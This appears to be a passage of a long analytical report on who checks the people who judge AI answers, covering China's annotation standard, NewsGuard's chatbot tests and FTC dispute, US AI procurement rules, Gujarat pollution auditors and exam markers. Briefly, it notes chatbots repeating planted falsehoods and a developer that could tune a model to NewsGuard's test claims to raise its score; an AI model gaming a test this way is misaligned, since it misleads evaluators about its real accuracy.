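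The final version is stricter about who verifies a batch by hand. The company must choose these people at random from annotators who didn't work on the batch. That makes it harder for two colleagues to approve each other's work, though both will have had the same training and may repeat its mistakes.

The final version also defines "annotator" to include reviewers, arbitrators and supervisors, so they must all pass the assessment. The draft defined the word more narrowly, as someone who produces annotated content. Testing arbitrators is a sensible way to address part of the problem of who checks the checkers, but the standard doesn't specify who tests the people who write the assessment.

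| | 2024 draft | 2025 final version |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the assessment | People who produce annotations | Also reviewers, arbitrators and supervisors |
| When they retake it | Periodically | Periodically, or after a major change in the rules |
| Separation of roles | Nobody holds two roles in one task | Annotator and reviewer must differ |
| Safety items | At least 30% of fine-tuning data | At least 3% of all data, and 200 items for each risk |
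| How an assessor checks annotators | Tests a random sample of them | Inspects records of their training, exams and work |

The last change weakens the scheme considerably. The draft would have had an assessor pick annotators at random, question them and look at their work. In the final version, the assessor instead checks that the company taught the right subjects, held the exam and kept the records. A company with an easy exam and complete records would pass these checks. The assessor still examines the annotated data, including its accuracy, which could reveal some bad work.

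### Thresholds for accuracy and for safety

The standard distinguishes functional annotation, which teaches a model to do a task, from safety annotation, which teaches it to respond safely to risky requests. For safety annotation, a company must discard a whole batch if more than 5% of the items fail verification. At least one reviewer must also approve each item.

The cut from 30% to 3% may be smaller in practice than it looks, because the final version also recommends at least 200 items for each risk. It lists 31 risks, so a company would need about 6,200 safety annotation items if each covered one risk. That is about 6% of a dataset of 100,000 items. Three percent of a dataset is more than 6,200 items only if the dataset has more than about 207,000.

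Most judgments of factual accuracy fall under functional annotation, for which the standard sets no maximum error rate. Someone must check a sample of every batch by hand. If the checker finds inaccurate content, the company has to redo it. If the checker finds illegal or harmful content, "the entire batch of the annotated corpus shall be invalidated". That wording comes from the draft, and the final version keeps the rule.

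If a batch of 10,000 answers contains 1,000 factual errors, a reviewer who checks 200 answers will find about 20 errors. Read literally, the standard requires the company to correct only those 20, so about 980 can remain. But if one of the 200 answers contains forbidden content, the company loses all 10,000. Annotators and their managers therefore have a much stronger reason to look for forbidden content than for factual errors.

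### Accurate answers and forbidden ones

The draft's rules on accuracy are good. Clause 6(d) requires companies to write annotation rules that lead to "authentic, accurate, objective, and diverse" data. Clause 8.2 requires checks on whether statements about geography, history and science are accurate, whether information is up to date, and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. It also counts answering an unanswerable question as a defect.

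The same clause excludes any content with safety or security risks from functional annotation, and Appendix C lists the main risks. Most of the 31 would be familiar to an AI company anywhere. They include ethnic discrimination, invasion of privacy, theft of trade secrets, and pornography. But the first group, headed "Contains content that violates the socialist core values concept", covers content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, undermines national unity, or "harms the image of the state".

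A true statement can harm a state's image. An accurate account of how the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 could easily fall under that entry, and an annotator who followed the standard would then have to reject the account, however good its sources.

The standard doesn't openly require annotators to approve false statements, and they can usually satisfy both sets of rules by leaving something out or declining to answer. For risky requests, the final version calls for a response that avoids the risk and gives "positive guidance". A model trained on such responses might therefore make few false statements about Chinese politics and still leave its users badly informed. Tallam's two reviewers disagreed about an answer that omitted a deadline, whereas the Chinese authorities have decided in advance that certain omissions are correct.

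An example in the standard shows how objectivity can suffer even on a harmless subject. The prompt asks for a description of Beijing for a traveller, and the model answer praises the city's history, scenery, culture and modern business district without mentioning any drawbacks.

The list of risks also includes scientific error. For services with high safety needs, such as medical information, it forbids content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". The final version gives the example of a request for instructions on building a perpetual motion machine. The good answer explains that such a machine would violate the laws of thermodynamics, and the bad one gives a design. In this case the safety rule makes the model more accurate. But "mainstream perception" is a weaker test, because an annotator who relied on it would reject a correct answer that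 most people disbelieved.

The final version replaces the draft's Appendix C with a reference to a list in a companion standard, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). The companion standard labels its list "informative", or for reference, whereas the draft labelled its own "normative", meaning part of the requirements. Despite the new label, companies following the annotation standard must still cover the listed risks in their safety annotation. The entries that the final version cites, on intellectual property and scientific error, match the draft's, and the companion standard also lists 31 risks, according to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions.

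### The official rationale and CSET's assessment

According to the introduction to the final version, the standard is needed because annotation determines how good and safe a model's answers are, and incomplete rules, poor staff management and unclear checks can introduce new risks. Elsewhere the document names the security risks of stolen data, leaks and data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants bad examples in the training data.

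These are real problems. The contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers was poisoning data on a small scale, and Scale AI left spreadsheets about its workers open to the public. Access controls, separate reviewers and records of every correction would help in both cases.

CSET accepts that the draft is partly about physical safety and preventing disinformation, but notes that its idea of safety also includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unflatteringly. The wording of Appendix C supports this reading. The official rationale and CSET's assessment are compatible, because the same procedures can keep out both sabotage and political criticism.

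The organisations behind the final version include the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, a research centre of the Beijing police, and AI companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. The draft named only three organisations, none of them a company. Firms that would have had to pay for the additional safety annotation may have argued for the cut from 30% to 3%, though the document doesn't explain the change.

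It is uncertain how strictly companies follow the standard. Tech Jacks Solutions lists it as recommended, not mandatory. According to CSET's translation, the companion standard supports the registration of AI services that can influence public opinion, and suggests using the two standards together for annotation. A company that needs to register a chatbot therefore has a practical reason to comply. But CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the companion's stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

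### Consistent judgments by a political standard

The assessment covers recognising safety risks, so annotators must know what the state considers unacceptable before they may work. A company can test this as rigorously as anything else by writing gold questions, having several annotators judge the same answers, and retesting everyone each month.

Suppose a test contains 100 answers, of which 80 are true and permitted, 10 are false, and 10 are true but forbidden. Two well-trained annotators each approve the 80 and reject the other 20. They agree on every item, which gives a kappa of 1.0, and both score 100% against the answer key. If someone treats their decisions as judgments of accuracy, half of the rejections are wrong. A third annotator, who judges only whether each answer is true, approves 90 and makes no factual mistakes, but scores 90% against the key and would fail a test with GAMUT's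 pass mark of 95%.

Neither kappa nor the test score would reveal this problem. The state wrote the test's political terms from the start, so nobody needs to take control of it from outside.

Companies could record first whether an answer is accurate and then, separately, whether the rules permit it. Researchers could use these records to measure factual accuracy and to see how much true material the rules exclude. The standard already requires separate rules for functional and safety annotation, and a record of the problems that checkers find. But it doesn't require annotators to judge the accuracy of answers they reject as forbidden, or companies to publish any of these records.

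The rules probably do little damage to factual judgments on subjects far from politics. A Chinese annotator checking an answer about chemistry has no political reason to get it wrong, and a second reviewer will catch some honest mistakes. On history and government, a high score shows that an annotator applies the rules well, but not whether they would recognise a true answer that the rules forbid.

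## NewsGuard and the United States government

NewsGuard is a private company that scores news sites for reliability and tests how often chatbots repeat false claims. NPR used its fact checks to grade chatbots. Steven Brill, who started Court TV, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the Wall Street Journal, founded the company in 2018. It writes its own criteria, whereas in China the authorities wrote the standard for annotators. But since 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, has demanded the company's records and restricted how large advertising groups may use ratings like NewsGuard's.

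### How a news site gets its score

A site can earn up to 100 points, according to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish significant amounts of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
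| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge, and discloses conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its authors and gives details about them | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site either all the points for a criterion or none. It admits that this makes some scores less precise, but considers partial credit impractical for people who rate thousands of sites.

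The total is therefore a rough guide to accuracy. A site that fails the first criterion may fail the second for the same reason and lose 40 points. If it passes everything else, it scores 60, or "Credible with Exceptions". A site that publishes nothing false, but fails on corrections, ownership, advertising labels, editors and authors, scores 62.5 and gets the same description. NewsGuard normally looks for at least one published correction a year, so a site could fail on corrections because it made no mistakes. An advertiser who uses only the score can't tell how the two sites differ, but readers can find out from the "Nutrition Label", a page that explains the verdict on each criterion.

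The most heavily weighted criteria also depend most on judgment. Anyone can check whether a site names its owner, but an analyst has to decide how much false content is "significant".

### Who the analysts are and who pays them

According to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*, its analysts are trained journalists who each sign a pledge of nonpartisanship. An analyst drafts the rating, then at least one senior editor and both chief executives review it. The published page names the writer and editors. NewsGuard does not describe an entry test for analysts or report how often two of them would independently reach the same verdict.

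If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst contacts it before publication and includes any relevant comments in the label. The site can also send a longer complaint, which NewsGuard publishes and links to the label. More than 2,000 sites have changed their practices after dealing with NewsGuard. However, complaints about a score go to NewsGuard itself, and nobody outside the company rules on them.

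NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), its lawsuit against the FTC, puts the number of rated websites at 12,765. If NewsGuard updated each site's label once a year, its chief executives would have to review about 50 labels every working day. Either most labels are updated less than once a year or these reviews are quick.

Individual subscribers pay NewsGuard $4.95 a month, but much of its revenue comes from firms that advise advertisers and from AI companies looking for trustworthy sources, according to WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026). Publicis, one of the world's largest advertising groups, led NewsGuard's first group of investors (MediaPost's *NewsGuard Sues FTC, Claims Omnicom/IPG Condition Unconstitutional*).

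### The charge of political bias

Newsmax, a conservative television network, has a score of 20. Under the current weights, a site can get that score only if it fails the two most heavily weighted criteria. Newsmax's spokesman told WTOP News that Brill, whom he called a Democratic activist and donor, started NewsGuard to deprive conservative media of advertising.

NewsGuard replies that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC and the conservative Daily Caller higher than the liberal Daily Kos. It adds that Newsmax competes for advertisers with conservative outlets that have better scores. These examples rule out a blanket policy against conservative sites, but NewsGuard chose them, and they can't show whether its analysts judge borderline cases evenly.

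A study presented by the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, found no bias against conservative outlets in NewsGuard's ratings. Small, highly partisan sites tended to score badly because they lacked editorial practices and transparency. Earlier research found that NewsGuard's ratings closely match those of other organisations, so its analysts are probably not unusually harsh, though the other raters could share their outlook.

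Bias could also come from the choice of criteria. If small conservative sites disclose less about themselves than large liberal ones, even fair analysts will give the conservative sites lower scores. Whether that is unfair depends on whether disclosure should count towards reliability. One could test the analysts for bias by having two with different politics independently rate the same sites.

### Testing chatbots with known falsehoods

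NewsGuard's chatbot test works more like a set of gold questions. The *AI False Claims Monitor* tests a chatbot on ten claims from the company's database of provable falsehoods, using three prompts for each claim. One is a neutral question about the claim, another assumes the claim is true, and a third is designed to elicit misinformation. An answer fails if it repeats the claim as fact or with only a warning to be cautious.

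In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated the false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard ran the test again in May, but readers have to fill in a form to get the report.

The 28% figure is a poor measure of how often ordinary users get false answers. All the questions concern falsehoods already spreading online, and a third of the prompts are designed to provoke a failure. If chatbots failed 50% of those prompts and 17% of the others, the average would be 28%. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends these prompts because some people do use chatbots to confirm their beliefs or to produce propaganda. That is a good reason to include them, and also to report results separately for each kind of prompt.

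Thirty prompts are also too few to rank chatbots with similar scores. Even if the results for each prompt were independent, a chatbot that failed 28% of them would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider because the prompts cover only ten claims, with three prompts each, and a chatbot that fails one prompt about a claim may also fail the other two.

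Refusals complicate comparisons over time. In September 2025 NewsGuard (2025) announced that the failure rate had almost doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%. But the chatbots had declined to answer 31% of the prompts a year earlier, and they answered all of them in August 2025. If refusals are counted as failures, the rate fell from 49% to 35%. The chatbots had become more likely to repeat falsehoods, but also more likely to correct them.

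NewsGuard has a stake in these results too. It licenses its database of false claims to companies and promotes its testing to AI developers, telling them it has cut failures by two-thirds or more (NewsGuard). A developer that licenses the database could use it to correct its model's answers about the claims the test draws on, which would raise the model's score without making it more accurate on other subjects. NewsGuard also offers an AI product, NewsGuard AI, which answers questions using only sources the company rates as generally reliable.

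### The test with NPR

NPR and NewsGuard divided some of these roles in their August 2026 experiment. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, along with its fact checks. Together they wrote a neutral and a leading question about each narrative, and NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots in mid-July. NPR then graded the answers.

NPR counted an answer as a successful debunk only if it began by correcting the falsehood, accurately analysed the claim or its sources at some point, and reached the right conclusion. Any other answer counted as some form of failure. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the narratives. Meta AI lost credit for an answer that attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

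Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use. NPR partly addressed the first objection with a second, more lenient comparison, which counted an answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than traditional search engines, even though a search page passed if just one relevant link avoided repeating the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the search engines.

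Using an outside grader is an improvement, but NPR still relied on NewsGuard for the correct answers. NPR also checked only the central claims, so an answer could count as a success despite a wrong date or number elsewhere.

The timing of a test can also change its result. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, NewsGuard asked AI tools about a video that made an unfounded allegation against a Senate candidate in Texas. Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the allegation. When AFP tested the tools later, after fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, the tools cited the fact-checkers (AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*). Like Google's retest of Full Fact's questions, AFP's test doesn't show how the tools handled the allegation when it was new.

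### The FTC's demand and the advertising order

NewsGuard's dispute with the government concerns its ratings of news sites. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media, possibly in violation of antitrust law. Donald Trump made him chairman in January 2025. On 20 May the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records since its founding in 2018, including its methods, finances, communications and customers' names.

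A month later the FTC proposed conditions for letting Omnicom, a large advertising group, buy its competitor Interpublic. Omnicom would have to stop making agreements that steered advertisers' money according to a publisher's political or ideological views. Newsmax complained that this wording would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard, and urged the FTC to go further.

The FTC's final order, in September 2025, defined political or ideological viewpoints to include "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". Omnicom may still act on such judgments at the "express and individualized direction" of an advertiser (FTC, 2025). NewsGuard reports that a long-standing client then decided not to renew its contract, citing the need for caution after "recent developments".

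NewsGuard also alleges that only Newsmax and groups it funds had asked for the change. The FTC cites a comment from the British broadcaster GB News as well.

### The case for each side

Antitrust law lets each advertiser decide for itself to avoid a website, but competing agencies may break the law if they agree to avoid it. A shared list of sites would make such an agreement easier. The FTC explains in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (Ferguson) that it was investigating whether such agreements existed. NewsGuard was one of 17 organisations with outstanding demands, along with advertising agencies and trade associations. FTC staff had narrowed NewsGuard's demand in January 2026, and the company had not shown any change in what it published. By the FTC's account, Ferguson's earlier remarks showed only that he wanted to enforce the law against boycotts.

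NewsGuard says the demand and the Omnicom order were retaliation for opinions that the First Amendment protects. It points to Ferguson's remarks and the demand's breadth and cost. NewsGuard's legal bills had reached almost 30% of its revenue from services that help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites. It also told the FTC that it had less than 0.1% of the market for such services, too little to be a plausible antitrust target.

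That figure makes it unlikely that NewsGuard's own list caused an industry-wide boycott. Some agencies could still have used the list to coordinate, which is what the FTC wanted to find out. The FTC argued that it had investigated many organisations, but it could still have been retaliating. Another of the 17, the liberal group Media Matters, persuaded a federal judge in August 2025 that the demand it received from the FTC was probably retaliatory. The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) left the judge's block on that demand in place while the FTC appealed.

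Ferguson himself wrote the decision rejecting NewsGuard's claim that he had retaliated against it. The FTC hears such petitions first, so NewsGuard had to go to court for an independent judgment.

### The lawsuit and the appeal

NewsGuard sued on 6 February 2026, asking the court to block both the demand and the Omnicom condition. The FTC withdrew the demand in April, just after it reached a settlement with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, that imposed conditions "materially identical" to Omnicom's. The FTC told the court that the settlement resolved the issues it had wanted the records for, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard argued that the settlement made things worse, because it now stood to lose business from four of the big groups.

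Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, meaning damage that a later victory couldn't put right. She did not decide whether the FTC had retaliated. NewsGuard appealed. The FTC argued that neither the withdrawn demand nor the merger terms had caused such harm, according to an August report (Perlman (2026), in *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*). The appeals judges also questioned NewsGuard about the harm it claimed at the hearing on 6 October (Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). They do not appear to have ruled yet, and the advertising conditions remain.

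The courts may never consider whether NewsGuard's ratings are accurate. NewsGuard's lawyers argue that the FTC's actions would be unconstitutional even if the ratings were biased. In 2025 a court in New York dismissed a suit by Consortium News, a left-leaning site with low ratings, holding that the ratings were protected editorial opinion. This protection also covers careless ratings, so a victory for NewsGuard would not certify its work.

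### Private ratings that customers enforce

A private rating can do serious damage if enough customers follow it. NewsGuard cites an industry estimate that the average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites, far more than an advertiser can examine. If the largest agencies all used the same minimum score by default, a wrongly rated site could lose most of its advertising even if the agencies had not coordinated. The IFCN's certificate became powerful in a similar way when Meta required it.

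The FTC's exception for advertisers' own instructions partly addresses this problem, because agencies can use NewsGuard only for advertisers that choose it. The government could reduce the danger further by requiring independent appeals, or by forbidding advertising agencies to agree on any common blacklist, whatever its criteria.

But the FTC's order specifically targets judgments about accuracy. Read literally, it stops Omnicom from deciding on its own to avoid a site because a rater found that the site publishes false medical claims. The order would apply equally to a partisan rater and to one that had passed every test of accuracy, so certification would not help. NewsGuard can still publish its ratings, but the government has made them harder to sell. Other raters may conclude that they can't afford to give a low score to an outlet with powerful friends.

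### "Truth-seeking" models in federal purchasing

The government also sets a standard of truth for the language models it buys. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from manipulating answers to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

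Most evaluators could accept the first principle, truth-seeking, as a definition of a good answer. The order's example of an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures is easy to check. The second principle is harder to apply, because someone has to decide whether a statement about race or sex is a finding or dogma. The order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it associates with DEI, yet researchers study both. A model that accurately summarised their evidence should satisfy the first principle, but a company that feared losing its contract might train the model to avoid the subject.

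The White House Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04. A vendor must normally supply an acceptable use policy, instructions for users, a way for users to report answers that break the principles, and documents describing the model, system or data. An agency can ask for more, including how the vendor trained the model and the results of its bias tests. The guidance discourages agencies from demanding secrets such as the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

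This evidence mostly describes how the company built the model and how people should use it. A vendor could supply all the basic documents without reporting how often the model gets facts wrong. The agency buying the model decides whether the evidence is good enough, but the guidance sets no qualifications for the agency's officials. It also sets no common test or maximum error rate, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Users who submit reports are also evaluating the model, and nobody has tested them either.

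The order directed the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive, with good reason. A single official answer key would give the government much more control over what models say, and a test for one agency's work might be useless for another's. An agency could still test accuracy on questions whose answers come from published records, have people outside the agency check the answer key, and report separately on disputes about neutrality.

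Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, so contracts signed since then should include the two principles. If a vendor breaks those terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. Companies can sell a different model to everyone else, but if they maintain only one, the officials who judge it for the government will also influence the answers the public gets.

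The FTC and the budget office treat judgments of accuracy differently. The advertising orders classify a rater's judgment of whether news is true as a political or ideological viewpoint, while the purchasing order requires federal officials to judge whether a model is truthful.

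## What checking the checkers achieved with pollution auditors and exam markers

The disputes over NewsGuard and the IFCN are partly about who pays the people doing the judging. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, economists measured how much that matters by changing who chose and paid the auditors who report on factories' pollution. Researchers have also studied essay markers in large exams, whose employers test them before they start and throughout their work.

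### Certified auditors who reported false readings

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Originally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that these auditors already had official approval. Each team had four members with degrees in fields such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the regulator had to recertify it every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the certificate.

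Auditors still made up readings on a large scale. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the samples for the fee they received. A reputation for leniency also brought in business, because plants could hire a different auditor.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the audit system for a random half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, while the other half kept the old system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the reformed group, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund whatever the result, which was enough to cover real measurements.

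Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. If an auditor invented the readings on ten visits, and each had a 20% chance of being rechecked, the colleges had about an 89% chance of rechecking at least one.

In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

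### What the reform changed

Near the end of the second year, the colleges took repeat measurements at plants in both groups. At plants under the old system, they found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported almost 85%, a gap of 29 percentage points. In the reformed group, the gap was about five points, roughly 80% smaller.

The readings for airborne particles show that the auditors had been cheating by favouring numbers just under the limit, which made a plant look legal but not suspiciously clean.

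| Share of particle readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Some false reporting evidently survived the reform, since auditors still put far more readings in this range than the colleges did.

The same audit firms reported differently under the two systems, so the result isn't explained by more honest firms volunteering for the new one. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself over the two years, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a legal reading at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The firms already knew how to measure pollution but lacked a reason to report what they found, so a harder certification exam would have done little.

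Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. A few very dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so better reports changed behaviour mainly where a plant had reason to fear being penalised.

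The researchers tested the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests that the pay had its own effect, though something else may have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could simply pocket a higher fee if nobody rechecked their work, and rechecks would be a weak deterrent if plants could still reward leniency with repeat business.

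The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits, very tentatively, at $7,300.

Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that it also adopted a predetermined fee. In August 2025 India's government issued national audit rules. Auditors can be certified by exam or on their qualifications and experience, and are then assigned at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and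 in the division of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

### How exam markers qualify and lose their place

Candidates don't choose or pay the people who mark their exams, so the main danger is that markers may read the same rubric differently or slowly change how they apply it. Testing companies call this slow change rater drift.

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) describes the checks on raters for English tests that about 1.7 million American pupils took in 2017. Applicants needed a four-year degree, an interview and references. They studied the rubric and sample answers, practised with feedback, and then scored a qualifying set of ten short answers on a scale from 0 to 2. To pass, they had to give the exact score on at least seven and never be off by two points. Anyone who failed got a second set.

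This is a low bar. If we ignore the rule about two-point errors, a rater who is right 60% of the time has about a 62% chance of passing at least one of the two sets.

The checks continued during live scoring. Experts had already scored about 5% of the answers, which were hidden among the rest to test the raters. Two raters independently scored another 15%. When either check suggested a problem, a supervisor reread some of that rater's work.

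English exam boards use a similar system for GCSEs and A levels, the national exams that pupils usually take at 16 and 18. If a marker's score for a pre-marked answer is too far from the agreed one, the board can stop the marker permanently or until they have had more training. It may also re-mark or adjust the marker's earlier work, according to *Marking and moderation*. Markers who work on paper can't receive hidden answers on a screen, so they send samples to a senior examiner. Official guidance from June 2026 still describes this practice (*How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026)).

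Hidden answers are better at exposing a collapse in a rater's accuracy than a slow decline. If 5% of the answers are hidden ones, a rater who scores 500 answers will see about 25 of them. For a rater who is right 85% of the time, accuracy measured on those 25 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a drop to 80% would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### What a qualifying test predicts

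Palermo analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to the hidden answers. The raters missed the experts' score by 0.15 points on average. Since the smallest possible error is one point, they must have given the exact score at least 85% of the time.

Performance on the qualifying sets predicted later accuracy only slightly. Raters who had missed by two points while qualifying but still passed later missed by about 0.02 points more per answer than others with similar qualifying scores. The test may be more useful than this suggests, because the weakest candidates failed and never scored live answers. Scoring experience, higher degrees and a current teaching job made no detectable difference. Palermo works for Measurement Incorporated, a test-scoring company, so he has a stake in the industry's methods.

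A longer test is a better check on raters. In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring* (Ricker-Pedley, 2011), 45 raters scored 75 essays from the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants, and then 100 more. Raters who were more accurate on the first 75 tended to be more accurate on the next 100. A test of only ten essays gave 13% of raters a different pass-or-fail result from the full 75.

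Even people with no relevant background can sometimes qualify quickly to score essays. In *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Attali, 2016), 48 people from an online crowdsourcing site spent about half an hour scoring 20 essays, seeing the correct score after each one. Eighteen passed, and 14 of them went on to score 100 more essays.

The newcomers' scores had a median correlation of 0.77 with the reference scores, compared with 0.88 for 16 veteran raters. But the reference scores were averages of the veterans' own scores, which gave the veterans an advantage. Both groups' scores predicted about equally well how the same students did on a separate test of reading and verbal reasoning. We can't tell from the study how much the newcomers learned in half an hour, since the test they took may mostly have picked out people who could already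 judge an essay.

Raters seem to score about equally well whether they train online or in person. *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face* (Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers, 2010) compared 120 experienced raters who trained online at home, online at a scoring centre, or in person. It found no clear difference in the quality of their scores, though online training was much faster.

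### How long the effect lasts

Many testing companies give raters a short calibration test before they start a scoring session. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) studied 46 experienced GRE raters and found that the influence of calibration on the first day lasted through at least three days of scoring. It concluded that daily calibration may be unnecessary. An employer can't infer from this result whether a certificate would still mean much after a year.

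Palermo followed raters for longer, typically a few weeks. Their accuracy as a group stayed about the same, but individuals varied considerably from day to day. An employer who watched only the group's average would have missed individual raters' bad days.

None of these studies compared supervised markers with unsupervised ones, so they show how accurate markers are under supervision but not how much the supervision helps. The Gujarat experiment included such a comparison, so it is much stronger evidence that checking works.

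### When the answer key is a panel's opinion

The engineering colleges in Gujarat checked auditors by repeating their pollution measurements with instruments. One mismatch proves little, because a plant's pollution changes from day to day, but an auditor whose readings are consistently lower than the colleges' is almost certainly cheating or incompetent.

Essays can't be remeasured in this way, so for the study by Wolfe and colleagues, at least three committee members scored each of 600 essays independently and then agreed on a score. Scoring directors chose 400 of these essays for the raters, leaving out the blank, off-topic and highly unusual ones.

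In England, one or more senior examiners usually set the "definitive mark", and the exam boards keep no formal record of who took part. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, accept that this mark may be wrong, especially when most examiners give a different one. They also point out that a board could improve its consistency figures by choosing answers that are easy to mark.

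Their analysis covers 16.4 million marks and re-marks, nearly all from the summer exams of 2017. They estimated that a candidate's chance of getting the grade the definitive marks would produce ranged from 96% for one mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, they estimated that more than 95% of candidates would get that grade or a neighbouring one.

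The boards checked markers in both subjects, so the gap probably has more to do with what the markers were judging. There may also be more than one reasonable mark for some essays, but the boards' systems count only one as correct. A mathematics examiner and an English examiner could therefore be equally careful and have very different records.

### What carries over to AI answers

Many judgments of AI answers are closer to a pollution reading than to an essay mark, because a second person can check a date or a number against an official document. Rechecking a chatbot's saved answer is even easier than rechecking a plant, because the answer won't have changed. Tallam's dispute over the missing deadline is more like essay marking, and a rater who fails a panel's test on such a question may simply disagree with the panel.

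Whether it is wise to pay raters for accuracy depends partly on what their answers are checked against. A bonus for matching an official document rewards raters for looking it up, but a bonus for matching a panel also rewards them for guessing what the panel will say. Some Community Notes raters seem to have guessed what the majority would say once their standing depended on the outcome.

The exam studies support testing AI raters instead of relying on their degrees or years of experience, but they don't show that specialist knowledge is unnecessary. Palermo's raters all had degrees, and they marked short school answers using a rubric. Raters who check AI answers often need facts that a rubric doesn't contain.

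Payment by the party being judged is a less serious problem when an AI company uses the ratings internally. Google needs to know where Gemini fails to improve it, whereas a plant in Gujarat gained nothing from an honest report. The incentives become more like Gujarat's when a company publishes its score or uses it to win a contract, because the company then benefits more from a lenient evaluator than a strict one. A contractor such as GlobalLogic also has a reason to make its raters look accurate to the client, so a recheck is more convincing if someone else chooses the rechecker and the answers to recheck.

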